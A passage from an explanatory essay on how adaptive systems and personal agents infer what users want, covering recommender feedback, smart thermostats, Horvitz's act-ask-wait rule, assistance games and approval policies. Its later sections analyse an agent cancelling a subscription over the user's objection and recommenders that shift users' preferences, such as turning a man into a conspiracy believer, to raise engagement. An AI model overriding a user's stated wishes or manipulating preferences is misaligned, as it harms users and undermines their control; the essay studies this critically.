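- People who had heard only about listening time used likes and dislikes on 3.0 fewer songs than people who had heard nothing, although their instructions did not mention likes.
- Younger and older people adapted differently. The promise led people under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips, compared with 1.3 more for older people.

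These reasons are convincing about the promise of recommendations but less conclusive about the larger and better-known difference between 11.7 and 6.4. If people press "like" only to get better recommendations, news about likes should affect them more when recommendations are on offer, but the team found no clear sign of this. People may have brought habits from services such as Spotify, or some of them may simply have acted on the hint.

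Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mainly from what people say they do. About 47 per cent of the participants described clear strategizing on their own accounts, but the team had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions, and the results varied considerably between sessions. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) asked 100 American users more directly in a survey reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*. Sixty-eight said that they had deliberately interacted with something to affect their own recommendations, and 62 said that they had deliberately avoided interacting with something for the same reason.

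Some users behave just as Søraker and Brey predicted. One listener in the music experiment hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a like to get more punk. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people described deliberately lingering on posts to send a signal, and even talking about a topic aloud in the hope that the platform was listening. One interviewee followed accounts without caring who ran them, comparing them to seeds that might grow into flowers.

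Other people try to be harder to read, which Søraker and Brey did not predict. They leave songs they enjoy unrated so that the service won't fill their feed with similar ones, and they look up anything embarrassing in a private browser window. One of Cen and colleagues' participants clicked "like" on things he disliked and "dislike" on things he liked, and left the room with videos playing, to be "purposefully unpredictable". A pet owner has no reason to do any of this, but these users expected the system to draw strong conclusions from whatever they did and wanted to limit what it could infer.

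### What adaptation does to the evidence

Strategization adds another unknown to the problem of belief and desire. Someone may skip a song because she dislikes it, or because she loves it but expects the service to play it too often if she listens. To tell which, an observer needs to know what she believes about the observer.

Suppose a listener enjoys 40 songs out of every 100 and usually clicks "like" on 10 of them. Then she reads that likes affect her recommendations. She starts clicking "like" on 25 of the songs she enjoys, plus 5 that she doesn't, because she wants to hear more from the same bands. Her likes have tripled, although neither her taste nor the songs have changed. If the service had introduced a new way of choosing songs that week, its staff could easily conclude that it had worked.

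Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, analyse this as a repeated game in which a platform first commits to an algorithm and the user then decides how to behave. As long as the algorithm stays the same and both sides want similar things, strategization can help the platform, because the user supplies cues it would otherwise miss. But how people behave under one algorithm poorly predicts what they would do under another. Cen and colleagues show that a platform can even do worse after it starts considering a wider range of possible users, which normally improves predictions.

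A platform might respond by switching to evidence that people don't think to control, such as how quickly they scroll. This works only until users find out and start controlling their scrolling too. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry argue that platforms should instead give people no reason to strategize, by offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. Their model assumes that users know exactly how the algorithm works, but users can be wrong about this, as was the man who walked past his thermostat every hour because of a feature he had already turned off.

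### Whether the habits spread to other people

Researchers have done less to test the claim that people will carry habits they form with machines into the rest of their lives. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, studied 22 children aged five to ten. A talking character on a tablet, controlled remotely by a researcher, told each child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly and that the word "bungo" would remind it to speed up. All the children learned to use the word, although eight needed reminders. They then talked to a second character, to a parent and to a researcher they didn't know, each of whom began to speak slowly at some point.

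| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character on the tablet | 17 of 22 |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 |
| A parent, later at home | 11 of 20 |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 |

A habit can therefore spread from a machine to people after a single session, but the children did not apply it automatically. They used the word matter-of-factly with the characters, while most of those who used it with a parent treated it as a game, and several parents called it a private joke. Most of the children waited politely for the researcher to finish the slow question. Hiniker and colleagues conclude that children take account of who they are talking to.

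This offers some reassurance about conditioning, but not much, because conditioned behaviour can also depend on the situation, and using an invented word that makes a parent laugh is very different from giving curt orders to a kitchen speaker for years. Hiniker told GeekWire that voice agents might still influence children's habits in subtle ways.

### Devices that work best for one person

A device that has learned one person's habits can lose what it has learned when someone else starts using it. Søraker and Brey give the example of a television that has adapted to its owner over a long time. An ordinary television works equally well for one viewer or five, but this one works best when its owner watches alone, so it may encourage her to do so. They connect this with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that people need shared experiences to have something to discuss.

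Søraker and Brey expected fewer problems where a compromise was possible, as with temperature. The Nest study suggests that they were too optimistic. One father in the study set the schedule by hand so that the thermostat would not learn from his family, who he thought chose extreme temperatures and forgot to change them before going out. A compromise may also fail to satisfy anyone. If one partner wants 19°C and the other 23°C, 21°C may suit neither of them. And a thermostat that registers only turns of the dial can't distinguish two people who disagree from one person who keeps changing her mind.

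People guard their recommendations in the same way. One of Cen and colleagues' participants avoided linking accounts with other people, in case those people's preferences started "poisoning" the algorithm. Another kept many YouTube accounts so that links from friends would not affect the main one. A third worried whenever a friend with different musical taste wanted to search for something on her phone, and tried to limit such searches. Engadget's *Stop getting bad YouTube recommendations with 4 simple steps* warns readers about children who use a parent's account, and explains how to delete the record of what they watched.

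Søraker and Brey mention the obvious remedy, a separate profile for each person. This stops one person's viewing from distorting another's recommendations, but it helps less when a family of four chooses a film together. Combining their profiles requires a rule for weighing one person's wishes against another's, which no amount of information about each person can supply.

These examples show that some people protect what a system has learned about them, sometimes by keeping others from using the system, but not that households spend less time together as a result. People also watch alone because they have their own phones, and would probably do so even if every service showed everyone the same videos.

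### Behaviour that differs between cultures

Søraker and Brey also worried about devices used outside the culture they were designed in. Gestures, facial expressions and body language vary between cultures, so a device built around the signs people use in one country may work less well for people elsewhere. If those people learned the foreign gestures to operate it, the technology would also make cultures more alike.

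Research on faces supports the first part of this. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed that research and concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions of anger, fear or happiness vary substantially between cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. The same expression can also accompany different emotions. A device that stops the music when its owner scowls may be wrong even if she is angry, because she may be angry about something else.

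A truly user-adaptive device avoids this problem in principle, because it learns what a particular user's scowl means from that user. This favours learned gestures over fixed ones. But a new device has no history with its owner, so it has to start from data about other people, who may come mostly from one culture.

Recommendation systems have a similar problem with uncommon tastes. Fedorova and colleagues model a service that can't learn every user's opinion of every item, so it summarises everyone's behaviour in a limited number of patterns, keeping those that account for most of the data. If a small group likes things that hardly anyone else does, the service may drop their pattern. It then has no information about what they like and shows them whatever is popular.

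In this model, people in the minority can behave quite consistently and still get poor recommendations, so being predictable and overt is not always enough. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, members of the majority can improve the minority's recommendations by engaging with a niche item more than they really want to. They have to engage enough that the service keeps the pattern, but not so much that it starts recommending the item to them in place of their favourites.

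The team also simulated such a campaign with records from Goodreads, a website where readers list and review books. In the simulation, most readers who liked popular books pretended to be interested in ten lesser-known ones. Recommendations to the readers who really wanted those ten books improved significantly, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Readers on TikTok run real campaigns of this kind to promote authors from marginalised groups. In the survey, 32 of the 100 users had tried to influence what other people saw.

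Søraker and Brey's fear that cultures will become more alike is harder to assess. People pick up foreign habits from films, travel and each other, so the contribution of a device would be difficult to isolate.

### Controls that few people use

Søraker and Brey thought that addressing these problems by letting users correct the system would defeat its purpose, because a device that needs constant correction is no longer unobtrusive. They also doubted that people would do it, given how many never learned to program a video recorder. Most would go along with whatever the device required, while the few who could configure it would gain more influence over shared devices.

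Figures from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 300 million daily users, suggest that they were right about how few people bother. According to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), about 29 per cent of users in a large sample gave negative feedback on at least one video during data collection. The other 71 per cent gave none, although most of them must have seen something they disliked.

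Controls also vary in how well they work. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested YouTube's for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser tool that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla assigned them at random to groups in which the button sent YouTube different kinds of feedback, or none at all. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to those a person had rejected. Compared with sending no feedback, the controls prevented the following shares of these unwanted recommendations, according to Mozilla:

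| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube objected that the study did not "take into account how our systems actually work", as Bonggolto reports in *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. In YouTube's defence, someone who rejects a video about a man who ate too many vitamins may be tired of medical stories, or may just not want that one. Mozilla assumed the first when it counted any similar video as a failure. Pressing a button is also behaviour that the system has to interpret.

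TikTok's controls did better in a more recent test. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers trained an account to receive cooking videos and copied it onto several devices. Cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed when a device kept watching them, and 16 per cent when it signalled disinterest only through its viewing behaviour. When it used the explicit controls, the share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no personalisation. This part of the audit covered a single topic, but it shows that a platform can build a control that works, and that someone who relies on her ordinary behaviour to change her feed may only partly succeed.

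Instagram lets people describe their interests in their own words, which makes the system somewhat easier to configure. *CLEAR* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on how the platform finds videos to match those descriptions. Under the old policy, it stopped looking for new matches once an interest reached a certain age. A more flexible policy raised by about 8 per cent the share of interests for which people watched a matching video for at least three seconds. The platform therefore still uses behaviour to judge whether it has understood what people wrote.

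Even good controls help only users who notice that something is wrong. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, returned to nine of the Nest households 12 to 21 months after installation. Most people had stopped looking at the schedule and touched the thermostat only to change the temperature. During the interviews, members of four households discovered that their thermostat was not doing what they thought. One couple believed that it sensed when they were at home and knew what temperature they liked, but one of their two Nests had no schedule. Another couple's Nest had cooled their empty house over a weekend. One man had not checked his thermostat for about a year and said "I just have faith in it", partly because it lit up when he put his hand near it.

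This supports Søraker and Brey's prediction that people will go along with a device, but counts against the idea that they will keep adapting to it. In the first months, owners edited schedules and monitored what the thermostat was learning. A year later they had mostly lost interest, and some were living with mistakes they didn't know about.

Household members also had unequal influence over the Nest. In 18 of the original 19 homes, a man was mainly in charge of the thermostat. Other members often took less interest and used the Nest like an ordinary thermostat. It still included their adjustments in its schedule, but they were less likely to know how to undo the resulting changes.

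### When the machine is cleverer than a pet

The comparison with pets is out of date. One of OpenAI's agents noticed that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication and drafted the invoice, which no dog could do. Current models can follow hints, understand a sentence such as "it's only for tonight" and connect a change in the heating with a message about a visitor. These abilities undermine Søraker and Brey's reason for expecting people to behave in simple and repetitive ways. A user no longer has to stick to three temperature changes a day if the system can tell which of twenty changes were exceptions.

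The rest of the argument depended on it much less. Søraker and Brey say that people also fail to infer each other's desires reliably. Even a brilliant guest who saw someone turn down the heating would not know whether she wanted it cooler every night, unless he knew about the pregnant daughter's visit. A better model makes better use of the evidence, but the evidence has to exist, and for a personal agent it mostly has to be in writing. An agent with access to the family's messages could have worked out why they had turned the temperature down, but not if they had arranged the visit in person. Users may therefore still have to adapt by putting more of their lives into calendars, messages and connected apps.

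Intelligence helps with some of the other challenges. A capable system may detect from the pattern of use that a child has picked up the tablet, and may interpret a gesture by its usual meaning in Japan. It still needs a rule for weighing the wishes of two people who share a room. Plain language makes controls easier to use, but people who trust a system are unlikely to check it. The owner who trusted his thermostat because it lit up would have better reasons to trust a model that drafts invoices, so he would have less reason to look for its mistakes.

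A cleverer system may also give people more reason to hide things. People are more guarded in front of an observer that remembers, generalises and acts on what it has seen. In the music experiment, people changed their behaviour more when they thought the results would affect them personally. The experiment didn't vary how clever the algorithm seemed, so it doesn't test this effect directly, but it gives a reason to expect that some kinds of adaptation will increase as the technology improves.

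### Being clear to a machine and being clear to a person

People constantly adapt to each other to make themselves understood. They speak slowly to foreigners, drop hints before birthdays and tell a host that they are cold. If making oneself clear to a thermostat is no different, what Søraker and Brey describe is harmless.

Making oneself understood by a system is sometimes just ordinary communication. If a woman tells her assistant that she wants the house cooler while her daughter is staying, she chooses what to convey, uses words whose meaning she did not have to discover by trial and error, and gives up nothing by saying them. Systems that understand language make this possible far more often than it was in 2007, and where they do, the objection is much weaker.

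Søraker and Brey's argument still holds where a system learns from everything a person does. A listener who tells a friend that she loved a song can add that she doesn't want ten more like it. On a music service that counts every play, playing the song also prompts the service to recommend similar ones. If she would enjoy the song but doesn't want those recommendations, she has to either give up the song or accept them, and some of Cen and colleagues' participants gave up the song.

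Conversation also lets people correct misunderstandings quickly. A friend who misreads a hint usually shows it by what she says next. The Nest's owners could see what it had done to the temperature but not what it had inferred about them. As a result, one thought he had pressed a button too often, and another thought he had spoiled the learning by deleting some settings.

Finally, friends work out together how to understand each other, and neither can change the rules for everyone at once. The children and parents who turned "bungo" into a joke changed what the word was for without anyone's permission. A platform, however, decides for all its users which actions count, may change this without telling them, and often has its own reasons for wanting them to watch or buy more. People can adapt to such a system with some success, but they usually have to guess at the rules.

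## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

An agent that has guessed what someone wants from her records still has to decide what to do. It can cancel the unused streaming subscription, ask her about it or leave it alone. Cancelling will please her if she thought she had already done so. If she is waiting for the new series, it will annoy her, and she may lose an old price the company no longer offers.

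Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a way for software to choose between acting, asking and waiting that designers still draw on. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can start something. Horvitz illustrated this with LookOut, a program inside Microsoft's email and calendar software. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something because of it. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was middling, LookOut asked her, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct.

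### Comparing expected values

Horvitz's method gives every outcome a value and weights it by its probability. For the subscription, suppose that cancelling is worth $10 to the user if she wants it and costs her $30 if she does not. A question takes $2 worth of her attention whatever she replies, and leaving things alone is worth 0. Assume for now that she answers correctly and the agent does as she says. If p is the probability that she wants to cancel, the expected values are:

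acting = 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

asking = 10p − 2

waiting = 0

Asking is better than waiting when p is above 0.2, and acting is better than asking only when p is above about 0.93. At p = 0.8, for instance, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 6. An agent that cannot ask should act when p is above 0.75.

Acting and asking both bring the user her $10 if she wants to cancel, so the choice between them doesn't depend on how useful the action is. The agent should go ahead without asking only if

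(1 − p) × cost of an unwanted action < cost of a question

Changing those two costs moves the thresholds a long way:

| Cost of an unwanted action | Cost of a question | Wait if p is below | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.993 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 7.5 or more | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If she could restore the subscription with one click, an unwanted cancellation might cost her only $3, and the agent could reasonably cancel even if it thought she probably wanted to keep it. If cancelling would erase years of family videos, the agent should ask first unless it is almost certain she wants to cancel.

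The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Suppose the agent puts p at 0.95 when it is really 0.8, meaning that only eight in ten users in this position want to cancel. The agent calculates that acting is worth 8 and asking 7.5, so it cancels. But acting is really worth 2 and asking 6, so the agent loses 4 by not asking. The opposite mistake does much less harm. An agent that puts p at 0.8 when it is really 0.95 asks and gets 7.5, when acting would have brought 8, so it loses only 0.5. With payoffs like these, a designer who doubts the agent's estimates should make it ask more often than the estimates imply.

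The values are also guesses about what the user wants. The agent can observe neither whether she wants to cancel the series nor how much she would mind losing it, so it has to infer the second to decide whether to act on its guess about the first. Horvitz gave LookOut default values and let users replace them or set the two thresholds directly.

### The cost of interrupting

A question is more disruptive in the middle of an exam than at the kitchen table. Horvitz let the values assigned to outcomes vary with the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, and less when she has a large screen and a new window covers nothing she needs. If she is in a hurry, going without help she wanted does more harm, so the software should act at a lower probability that she wants help.

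The last two rows of the table show that when a question costs $6, the agent should ask only if p is between 0.6 and 0.8, and that from $7.50 upwards it should never ask. But the subscription will still be there in the evening, when a question is cheap again, so it is often best to wait and ask then. LookOut did something like this on a scale of seconds. Horvitz's team measured how long several users looked at a message before they opened the calendar themselves, and found that the time increased with message length and then levelled off. LookOut delayed its offers accordingly.

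This kind of timing also requires inference, because the software has to judge from outside whether someone is busy. *When Should an AI Act?* (2026), a paper on design, points out that the same visible scene can mean different things to a user depending on place, time and state of mind. A woman sitting still in front of a screen may be free to talk or about to solve a problem.

Horvitz also recommended that software do less when it is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week. Personal agents do much the same when they draft an invoice and leave the user to send it. The draft saves her most of the work if she wants it, and takes only a glance if she doesn't.

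### Assistance games

In Horvitz's method, the designer decides that the software may ask. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a goal that would give a machine its own reason to ask. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, what each of them does, and a quantity θ (theta) representing what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and learns more by watching the human, who knows these starting probabilities. The solution is the pair of strategies with the highest expected reward over time.

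The robot does well only if the human gets what she wants, and she knows more about that than it does, so her reactions are useful to it. In the subscription example, a robot that puts p at 0.8 expects 6 if it lets her decide and 2 if it goes ahead, so its own goal gives it a reason to ask. It also has a reason to stop when she objects, because her objection is evidence that the action was unwanted. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that a robot that loses confidence in its reading of the person will typically choose not to act. The reasons to ask and to stop disappear as the robot becomes certain. At p = 1, acting is worth 10 and asking only 8.

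An assistance game also runs over many turns, which a single comparison of expected values leaves out. The agent may learn from one answer about the streaming service how the user feels about a dozen other small monthly charges. A question can then be worth asking even if p is below 0.2 for this charge.

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach as well. When tidying a room with a robot, she might put away the most puzzling object herself, even if another is closer, because the robot will learn most from seeing where it goes. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found such teaching in the solutions to larger games. The robot interpreted the human's actions as lessons, and she got more of what she wanted.

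Those solutions were hard to find because the earlier method had to plan what the human would do under every possible θ at once. With 5 actions and 10 possible values of θ, it had to consider 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations at each step. Malik and colleagues removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows θ.

Such teaching is close to what Søraker and Brey feared, in that the human changes her behaviour because a machine is watching. It is harmless in the game because both players know she is doing it and want the same outcome. The game does not describe an agent supplied by the streaming company, because the company would prefer that she keep paying.

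The robot's reason to defer depends on its model of the human, and a wrong model can remove it. Suppose the agent believes that the user gives the wrong answer three times in ten, perhaps because it thinks she says no to anything unexpected. With p at 0.8 it then calculates:

asking = (0.8 × 0.7 × 10) − (0.2 × 0.3 × 30) − 2 = 5.6 − 1.8 − 2 = 1.8

Acting is still worth 2, so the agent cancels without asking. If she knows what she wants, asking would have been worth 6. The outcome is worse if the agent starts with an estimate of 0.9. By Bayes' rule, a clear "no" from her then lowers the estimate only to about 0.79. Acting is better than waiting above 0.75, so the agent still calculates that she wants the subscription cancelled and cancels it over her objection.

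The agent can also go wrong by leaving out a possibility. For example, the user may pay for the service so that her mother can watch it on another account. If no value of θ covers that case, more evidence may only make the agent more confident in a false conclusion, until it calculates that asking isn't worthwhile. The original game assumed that the human acts rationally. Malik and colleagues relaxed this assumption, but a designer still has to choose some model of how people act, and Armstrong and Mindermann's results imply that behaviour alone cannot show whether the choice was right. I think assistance games explain well why a machine should consult people, but they offer much less protection against a machine whose confidence is unjustified.

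### What a question can find out

Users can express desires in words that they couldn't convey through clicks. The user might reply, "Cancel it at the end of January, but keep it if my mother is still watching," which refers to a future date, sets a condition and involves another person. If she also explains that she is saving money until her new job starts, the agent has some basis for deciding what to do about her gym membership, which she didn't mention. A student who says she wishes she watched fewer videos provides evidence about her desires that more evenings of watching would not.

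An answer is still behaviour, however, and needs interpreting. Ruth may say yes to another video at 12:40 a.m. and ask on Sunday afternoon for an earlier bedtime. She may be sincere both times, so asking her doesn't tell the designer which answer to follow.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. A tired user could say yes to either "Do you want to stop paying for a service you haven't opened since spring?" or "Do you want to keep access to the series you saved?", so the agent would receive opposite instructions depending on which question it sent.

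One question takes only two dollars' worth of attention, but an agent with access to someone's email, calendar and bank account could easily find forty to ask each day. Answering them all would be a job in itself, and Tennenhouse hoped to spare people that kind of work.

An obvious way to reduce the number of questions is to get instructions in advance. The user could tell the agent to cancel any subscription she hasn't used for three months, but that rule would also cover the backup service for her photographs, which she pays for and hopes never to need. People write such rules with ordinary cases in mind and can't list every exception beforehand. An agent that understands language may notice that a backup service is different and check with her first, but then it is relying on its own judgement about when her rule applies.

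### How well assistants choose their moments

Capable assistants that speak up unprompted are recent, and there is little evidence about them. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (Tao An, 2026) surveys research on always-on assistants, such as those in smart glasses, and organises it around what is essentially Horvitz's rule, that an assistant should intervene only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers defined that cost carefully, but their software could do little once it had interrupted. Since 2024, researchers have had capable agents but have counted only parts of the cost, such as false alarms or mental effort.

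An considers measurement the main obstacle. A health app can decide at random whether to send a reminder at a given moment, then check a short-term outcome that researchers have already validated. Nobody has an equivalent measure for an assistant that may mention an unpaid invoice one moment and a scheduling conflict the next. Without an agreed measure of success, developers have nothing reliable to train such an assistant on.

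Tests suggest that current AI models are too quick to speak in group conversations. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) replayed conversations and compared the points where models chose to contribute with those that people had marked as ideal or acceptable. The models had difficulty finding a suitable moment and tended to speak early.

How an assistant interrupts can matter as much as when it does. *Jarvis* (2026) tested a spoken assistant in meetings where participants planted errors for it to catch. In one part it spoke up directly, and in the other it raised a virtual hand and waited for permission. The average rating for not being intrusive rose from 3.57 to 4.70 with hand-raising, although participants judged its timing about equally appropriate in both parts. The hand-raising part always came second, so some of the improvement may be due to participants getting used to the assistant.

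The most detailed evidence comes from *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a trial by researchers at Google DeepMind and Cornell University. Sixteen employees of a large software company used an experimental text editor for a week. They set up AI "partners", each with a role and a condition for stepping in. One partner, for example, was meant to supply research findings when the writer was trying to back up an example. Whenever the writer paused for five seconds, finished a sentence or selected some text, a language model checked whether any partner's condition applied. If one did, a small tag appeared beside the text, and clicking it opened a suggestion phrased as a question. Ignored tags faded after 15 seconds.

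The partners offered 1,100 suggestions, and the writers ignored 58 per cent of them. What they did depended on what had prompted the suggestion:

| What prompted the suggestion | Suggestions | Ignored | Opened only | Had the AI write or revise text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| The end of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

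A writer who pauses may be stuck, or may be thinking about the next sentence and want to be left alone. Selecting a passage is closer to a request for help, and writers accepted far more help after doing so than after pausing. This fits Søraker and Brey's view that machines infer desires best from overt behaviour.

Participants still rated the partners' timeliness at 7.9 out of 10 and their helpfulness at 8.1. They could ignore so many suggestions and still give high ratings because a small tag that fades by itself takes almost no effort to ignore. If a question costs 10 cents and a useful action is worth $10, the question is worth asking whenever the probability that it leads to a useful action is above 0.01. One participant even complained that no partner appeared at what would have been a good moment. A phone notification or a voice in a meeting would need to be useful much more often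 to earn the same ratings.

The trial also showed limits of asking and planning ahead. One writer said that asking her what she had missed was useless if she didn't know enough to answer, a problem she called "unknown unknowns". Participants used 35 of the 54 partners they created in only one writing session, so instructions that suited one piece often didn't carry over to the next. All 16 participants already used AI for writing weekly or daily, and the trial had no comparison group. Zhang and colleagues present it as an exploration of designs and do not claim it shows that proactive help improves writing.

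All these studies concern help that someone can ignore. When a personal agent runs an errand, it matters more whether the agent notices that its instructions leave something important open, and asks before going ahead. An assistant could time its messages in a group chat perfectly and still book a hotel in the wrong part of Lisbon because it didn't recognise that the district mattered.

### What an agent may do without approval

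Companies that sell personal agents mostly sort actions by type and require the user's approval for some types, rather than leaving this decision to a calculation. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, asked for confirmation before a purchase and required the user to watch while it did certain critical tasks, such as sending emails. OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers, according to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses*.

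Dots follow a similar pattern. Southern reports that their unprompted research is read-only, and in OpenAI's television example only the refund request needs approval. This roughly follows the rule about harm, since an unwanted look at a shop's website does the user little harm and an unwanted transaction may do a lot. Another advantage of fixed types over thresholds is that an overconfident agent still has to ask. But actions of the same type can differ enormously. An email accepting a job needs approval, even though one telling a friend that the user is running five minutes late does not.

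Users can adjust the division. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let people set preferences for what a dot may do, and a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that the user can pause it at any time. According to Ortiz, a new activity view lets people monitor, stop or redirect the dot's background work. These controls go further than LookOut's two thresholds but, like the feedback options on Kuaishou, help only the people who use them.

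Even when a system asks, people may stop paying attention. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a week of figures for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant. In interactive command-line sessions, Kiro asked for permission before 15.8 per cent of its tool calls (steps such as editing a file or running a test), and users approved 97.1 per cent of the requests. Users were therefore interrupted about 158 times in every 1,000 tool calls to prevent four or five of those calls. In 13.4 per cent of sessions, users had turned approvals off from the start.

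If every approval meant that the user wanted the action, p would be about 0.97, and asking would be worthwhile only if an unwanted action were at least 34 times as bad as the interruption. An unwanted database deletion easily meets that threshold, but an unwanted edit to a test file that the user can restore in seconds does not. The true value of p may be lower, because people who are "tired of approving every single request", as one user put it, probably approve some requests without reading them. The approval rate alone can't show how often this happens.

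Kiro's new setting lets a language model make most of these decisions. The model reviews any action that the user's own rules don't cover. It approves actions that look routine, blocks those that look unsafe, and asks the user when it is unsure. Users should then get fewer and more serious questions, which they are more likely to read. But overconfidence is again a problem, because the user never sees the cases where the model is confident and wrong. A safety review also doesn't check whether the user wants the action. For example, almost any safety review would allow an agent to cancel a streaming subscription, even if the user wanted to watch a new series starting the next day.

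## Checking the inference after the system has acted

After an agent cancels a user's streaming subscription, her response gives it more evidence about what she wanted. She may thank it, complain, sign up again or say nothing. She may say nothing because she is pleased, because she hasn't noticed, or because signing up again is too much trouble, so the agent shouldn't count the lack of a complaint as success. An agent that predicted her silence would have been right in all three cases, so even perfect predictions of behaviour don't show that it understood what she wanted.

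### What acceptance measures

Suppose an assistant plays jazz by default every evening in 100 kitchens. In 40 of them, people want jazz. In the other 60 they don't, but 70 per cent of those households, or 42, leave it on to save effort. Acceptance is therefore 82 per cent, although more than half of the households that accepted the jazz did not want it. If w is the share of people who want the action and s is the share of the others who put up with it,

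acceptance = w + (1 − w) × s

When s, the share of households not wanting jazz that leave it on anyway, is as high as 0.7, acceptance is weak evidence about w, the share that want it. If only 10 households in 100 wanted jazz, acceptance would still be 73 per cent. If 40 wanted it, jazz would stay on in 82 kitchens. But if the assistant played jazz only on request, and 70 per cent of those same 40 households didn't ask, it would play in only 12.

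Rejection is better evidence than acceptance here, because all 18 households that turned the jazz off had made an effort to do so. Repeated acceptance adds little evidence. A household that leaves the music on for thirty evenings may have decided only once that it wasn't worth getting up, but a poorly designed system would count each evening as separate evidence that the household likes jazz.

### When acting changes the preference

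After a year of jazz, some of the 42 households may come to like it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed preferences that adapt to the available options, like those of the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, because the fox doesn't choose to change his mind and doesn't notice why he has. He also distinguished it from learning. An adapted preference tends to reverse when the options change, but someone who has tried both city and country life and learned that they prefer the country should still prefer it if a flat in the city becomes available.

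An assistant helps decide which options its user sees. If it only ever suggests hotels near the station, the user may come to think she likes staying near the station. Her later bookings will then agree with the assistant's original guess, even if that guess was wrong at the time.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate such changes before a company releases a new recommender:

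1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders offered each user and what the user chose.
2. Train a model to estimate a user's current preferences from the record so far. Nobody can observe the preferences, so the training rewards estimates that make the user's next choice likely. This step needs an assumed rule linking preferences to choices, and the team used a form of noisy rationality.
3. Simulate users with the new recommender. It offers items, the simulated user picks one, the model updates the user's preferences, and the cycle repeats.
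4. Compare the resulting preferences with a baseline. One baseline is what users preferred at the start. Another is what they would come to prefer if the recommender picked items at random, which the team calls "natural preference shifts".

The comparison asks how much users would value the items they chose if they had the baseline preferences instead of their new ones. The team tested the idea on simulated users whose true preferences it knew. Higher scores in this table mean more value to the user:

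| Recommender | Judged by preferences at the time | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises engagement with the next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises engagement over the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Same, but with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only engagement (the first column) would choose the second recommender. That recommender did well by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by the users' original preferences, what it gave them had slightly negative value.

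A real company would have to rely on the learned model's estimates instead. In a second test, in which the recommenders also learned from simulated users, the learned model's estimate of the three scores combined was 7.17 for the long-run recommender, whose true total was 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalised version, whose true total was 15.52. The estimates ranked the two correctly but were much too high for the worse one.

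Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting users' preferences, so the results don't show how often real recommenders do it. A random feed is also an odd baseline for what is natural, since people don't choose films at random. And the method detects change without showing whether it is bad, so it would flag a recommender that introduced someone to opera as well as one that made her angrier.

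### Which version of the person should judge

To decide whether a change was bad, a designer has to choose whose preferences count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this as he is now, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a believer, and to a believer each further exposure is worth 100. If the recommender stops, he returns to his old self. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0. There are at least three ways to judge the recommender, and each can approve a bad result:

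- **By Bob's current preferences at each moment.** The first three exposures are worth −100, 100 and 100. The total is positive from the third exposure onwards, so a recommender that plans at least that far ahead should convert him.
- **By his final preferences.** Once converted, Bob approves of everything the recommender did, including the first exposure. Converting him is worthwhile immediately.
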